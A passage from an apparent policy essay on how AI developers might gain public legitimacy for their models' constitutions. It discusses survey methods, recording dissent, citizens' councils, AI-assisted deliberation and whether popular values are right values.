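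| Americans, if the sample matches the world's population | 40 | 15.5 points |

A company would therefore need to survey at least 1,000 people for each description of who wrote the text, with separate samples for the countries it cares about. Without the country samples, nobody would know if a text that passed worldwide had been rejected by most people in several countries.

These margins also cover only random sampling error. Surveys after the referendums in Ireland and Chile underestimated the No vote by about 8 to 15 points, probably in part because opponents were less willing to answer. Suppose 1,000 people start the test, 200 drop out, and 70% of the rest approve. If everyone who dropped out would have voted no, approval among all 1,000 would be 56%. The researchers should report this worst case along with the main result.

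The pass mark is partly a political choice, as the argument over British Columbia's 60% rule showed. Whatever the pass mark, the company must not be able to repeat the test quietly until the text passes. A text with 58% support has about a 10% chance of reaching 60% in one sample of 1,000 people, but a 41% chance of doing so at least once in five samples. Registering every attempt publicly would prevent the company from hiding failed attempts.

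Even a clear pass would have limits. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (Abiri, 2026) treats legitimacy as the belief, among people subject to power, that those who hold it do so rightfully. The test would measure something close to that belief, but among people who had just spent an hour or two with the text, which most users will never do. The result would also stop applying once the company substantially rewrote the document, as OpenAI did in October 2026. The company could accurately announce that most people in a random sample were willing to accept this version after reading it.

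### Recording dissent and answering recommendations

A developer that published only the final text of its AI's constitution would leave out the views of the people who lost the argument. Beltoft and colleagues would mark each provision as settled, contested or underdetermined. A provision is contested if people still disagree about it after informed discussion, they disagree about values rather than facts, and the dissenters are an identifiable group rather than a few individuals. The constitution would include the minority's wording next to the majority's, and the same body would draft both so that the minority's version is written equally well. An underdetermined provision is one that the drafters deliberately leave open, for example because countries' laws conflict.

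Beltoft and colleagues compare this to dissenting opinions in court, which later judges sometimes adopt. Readers can also use the record to check whether the same group loses every time. It is less clear what a model should do with a contested provision. The model could explain both views, follow the majority by default while letting some users choose the minority version, or refer the matter to a person. A provision on whether to alert a teenager's parents would still need a default, and one side would dislike it.

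Beltoft and colleagues propose that a joint committee of developers and citizens decide which provisions to include. They tested this in a computer simulation with 1,000 citizens and 50 committee seats, half for developers and half for citizens drawn by lot. The process still worked reliably when up to 55% of citizens were dishonest and tried to insert harmful provisions. But the simulation assumes that every developer is honest, so 55% of the 25 citizen seats comes to only about 14 dishonest members out of 50. The same assumption explains why the process became almost completely safe when developers held three quarters of the seats. People who worry about a company's power will not accept that developers can be assumed honest.

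Even without any dishonest citizens, the committee couldn't keep up. It could handle 20 items a round, and after 100 rounds 465 were still waiting. A real developer that let millions of people propose rules would need some way to decide which proposals to consider.

It would be simpler to require the company to say whether it had adopted, changed or rejected each recommendation, and why. Weinberg (2026), in *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy*, suggests that organisers and independent auditors use AI to match recommendations to later decisions and publish the results. This would make it harder for a company to claim to have listened while adopting only the easy parts. It is still untested whether this would also make rejections easier to accept.

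Abiri also wants stable public records of changes, and an impartial body where people can challenge both a decision and the rule behind it. Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions on what users may post, is partly such a body. In Abiri's view, a board like this can justify how a company uses its power, but not why the company should have it. That is a fair limit on all these remedies, though a company is still easier to argue with if it has to give reasons.

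### A standing council, and what it should decide

Frazier, a law professor, proposes giving the public some power over AI companies through government contracts. His People's AI Constitution Council would consist of 100 randomly selected Americans, who would serve for two years after three months of training. They would choose three constitutions rather than write their own. AI companies, research organisations and members of the public who had collected 100,000 signatures could submit texts. A company would have to train its models on one of the three chosen constitutions if it wanted certain federal contracts, but could otherwise ignore them. A government body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, would assess the submitted texts and could reconvene the council if AI advanced too far for the existing constitutions.

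The council has three advantages over a single assembly run by a company. Its choice has consequences that no company controls. It approves three texts, which leaves room for disagreement about values. Its members compare complete documents, so they are less likely to combine popular clauses that don't work together.

But the training materials would come from experts in government and industry, so AI companies could help brief the people who judge their texts. Members who spend two years on the subject will also come to resemble the public less in what they know and think, which weakens the claim that the council mirrors the public. Because no one outside the council would vote, Frazier's plan would show only that a representative group endorsed three constitutions. The wider public could still dislike all of them.

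Landemore, a political theorist at Yale, has a more ambitious plan for a global constitution. AI systems would first consult hundreds of millions of people and produce a draft within months. People would then discuss it with one another online. If time allowed, local and national assemblies would follow, with referendums where possible. A final global assembly could then ratify, amend or replace the earlier drafts. The constitution would have no legal force, but Landemore hopes it would acquire moral weight, as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights did.

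This plan comes closer to ratification than Frazier's, because people outside the original process could reject its draft. But its most democratic steps come last and would happen only if there were time. If AI moves as fast as Landemore fears, the world might be left with the first draft, based on answers from people who use a few companies' chatbots. She accepts that such a draft would have limited legitimacy, but replies that many respected constitutions were written without women and improved later. Those constitutions improved because the people they excluded fought for the vote, and a global AI constitution would need a similar way for outsiders to force a change.

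Others want assemblies to consider AI policy more broadly. Citizens' Track on AI campaigns for community assemblies and global deliberation in international negotiations. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026), Landemore and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's former digital minister, propose a global assembly on how fast AI should advance. Even if such an assembly earned wide trust, that would not show whether the public accepts a particular model's values.

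Limiting the questions put to an assembly also helps. In *What an AI Citizens’ Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide*, Xiyue (2026) argues that assemblies are well suited to setting values and acceptable risks, and to judging afterwards whether institutions respected them. Xiyue considers them badly suited to diagnosing a technical fault or choosing an emergency response, which require speed, specialist knowledge and sometimes secrecy. An assembly could still decide in advance what officials may do in an emergency.

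For an AI constitution, members could decide how a model should balance a teenager's privacy against her safety, while engineers worked out how to recognise signs of self-harm. But these tasks sometimes overlap. If the engineers' method raises many false alarms, it changes the balance between privacy and safety, and the members should hear about it before the company goes ahead.

### Can AI tools widen participation?

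AI can translate discussions, explain technical documents and summarise thousands of comments, which could let many more people take part than fit in an assembly hall. Weinberg expects benefits but warns that summaries tend to understate disagreement. In his example, 200 of 10,000 comments on a transit plan concern its effect on one immigrant neighbourhood, and the software files them under "community impact" or drops them, which participants can't easily discover. No international standard exists for certifying such tools, and Weinberg wants independent tests to show that they preserve minority views as well as human summarisers do.

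Some people may also stay away from a deliberation if AI helps run it. In February 2025, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch surveyed 1,850 people in Germany for *Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation* (2025). Each person read descriptions of six tasks involved in running a deliberation, such as summarising arguments or checking facts. The researchers randomly assigned three of the tasks to AI and three to humans. When AI did a task, people were less interested in taking part, by 0.30 points (about 0.15 standard deviations), and rated the quality of the deliberation 0.29 points lower (about 0.22 standard deviations).

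These effects are modest, and they come from people who read descriptions of such a system rather than used one. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch acknowledge that people might become more positive after using it. But someone deciding whether to accept an invitation usually hasn't used one either. The penalty was concentrated among people who saw large risks or few benefits in AI, and it was small or absent among enthusiasts. This would be a particular problem for an assembly on a model's values, because the people most likely to object to the model would also be the most likely to decline. Organisers could reduce the problem by offering a version run by humans.

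A more radical idea is to let AI agents deliberate on people's behalf. The November 2026 study that ran the simulated discussions described above, by researchers at the University of Chicago and Google DeepMind, also involved 746 real people in the United States. Each tried three ways of dividing a budget for AI safety, in random order. In one, they discussed the budget themselves with four AI agents. In another, an agent interviewed them and then represented them in a discussion with other agents. In the third, a single AI system interviewed them and wrote the policy alone.

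Average satisfaction was 7.6 out of 10 for direct discussion, 6.9 for representation by an agent and 6.1 for the single AI system. The researchers report that agents closed 68% of the gap in satisfaction between the single system and direct discussion, and 82% of the gap in perceived fairness. The 68% comes from a separate questionnaire, and on the 10-point ratings agents closed only about half of the gap (0.8 of 1.5 points).

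Nobody in the study discussed the budget with other people, so the study can't show how agents compare with a citizens' assembly. Participants split evenly when asked to imagine that comparison.

In a larger set of simulations, agents influenced the final budget more when they were instructed to write longer messages or cooperate less. Agents that spoke later also had more influence, and agents based on Anthropic's Claude had more influence than those based on four other models. A person who knows how to instruct an agent, or can choose a better one, could therefore gain an advantage unrelated to her arguments. Limiting message length and randomizing the speaking order would deal with some of these advantages. Of the human participants, 80% were moderately or extremely worried about manipulation.

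Agents could be useful for consulting people on hundreds of detailed rules that no assembly has time to discuss. But if a person's agent deliberates for her, she misses most of the process that is supposed to improve her judgement. Participants still revised their own budgets after their agents' discussions, though slightly less than after taking part directly. An agent also can't accept a decision for somebody. Liz Barry and Joseph Gubbels make a related criticism of simulations that replace citizens' voices with algorithmic versions, according to the summary of an essay series, *Deliberative Approaches to Inclusive Governance*. At a minimum, a developer that used agents would have to show the result to the people they represented and let them reject it.

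### Should values be popular or right?

All of this assumes that public backing matters. Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, argue that developers should not align AI with people's aggregated preferences, because those preferences are often bad. Roughly 30% of adults worldwide think children need physical punishment to be raised properly. Surveys find that most people reject homosexuality in countries that together have well over two billion adults. People also tend to reward a chatbot for agreeing with them, even if they say they want it to be accurate.

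Kazeev and Phan want every model to meet a minimum standard whatever the public thinks. Each model should solve the user's problem competently, within limits set by accuracy, honesty and respect for the rule of law. Above that minimum, models should adapt to local customs and to reasonable disagreements, such as how much weight to give the individual or the family. They support open public processes, but point out that a fair procedure can produce a bad rule.

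Critics of relying on public approval are right that popularity doesn't make a value correct, and a developer should not let a vote decide whether its model tells the truth about vaccines. Their evidence is stronger against copying ratings and opinion polls than against assemblies, which exist partly because first reactions are unreliable. But assembly members who hear good evidence can still reach an unjust conclusion.

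Kazeev and Phan's minimum standard also settles fewer questions than they suggest. They say it would prevent a model from endorsing caste segregation, but a model could meet the standard while describing a segregation law accurately and helping people to obey it. To rule this out, the developer needs a further principle of equal treatment. Somebody has to defend that principle by moral argument, because Kazeev and Phan's test for the minimum, an external benchmark such as the facts or a measurable outcome, doesn't supply it. The minimum doesn't settle the teenager's case either, because a model can be honest, competent and lawful whether or not it alerts her parents.

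A developer can therefore treat whether a rule is right and whether the public backs it as separate questions. It could refuse to put basic rights and honesty to a vote, explain why, and test whether the public accepts the rest of its rules. It should still ask people about the fixed rules and publish the answers. If most people in some country wanted the model to treat same-sex couples worse than other couples, the developer could refuse and defend its decision on moral grounds, but it could not claim that the public there backed equal treatment.
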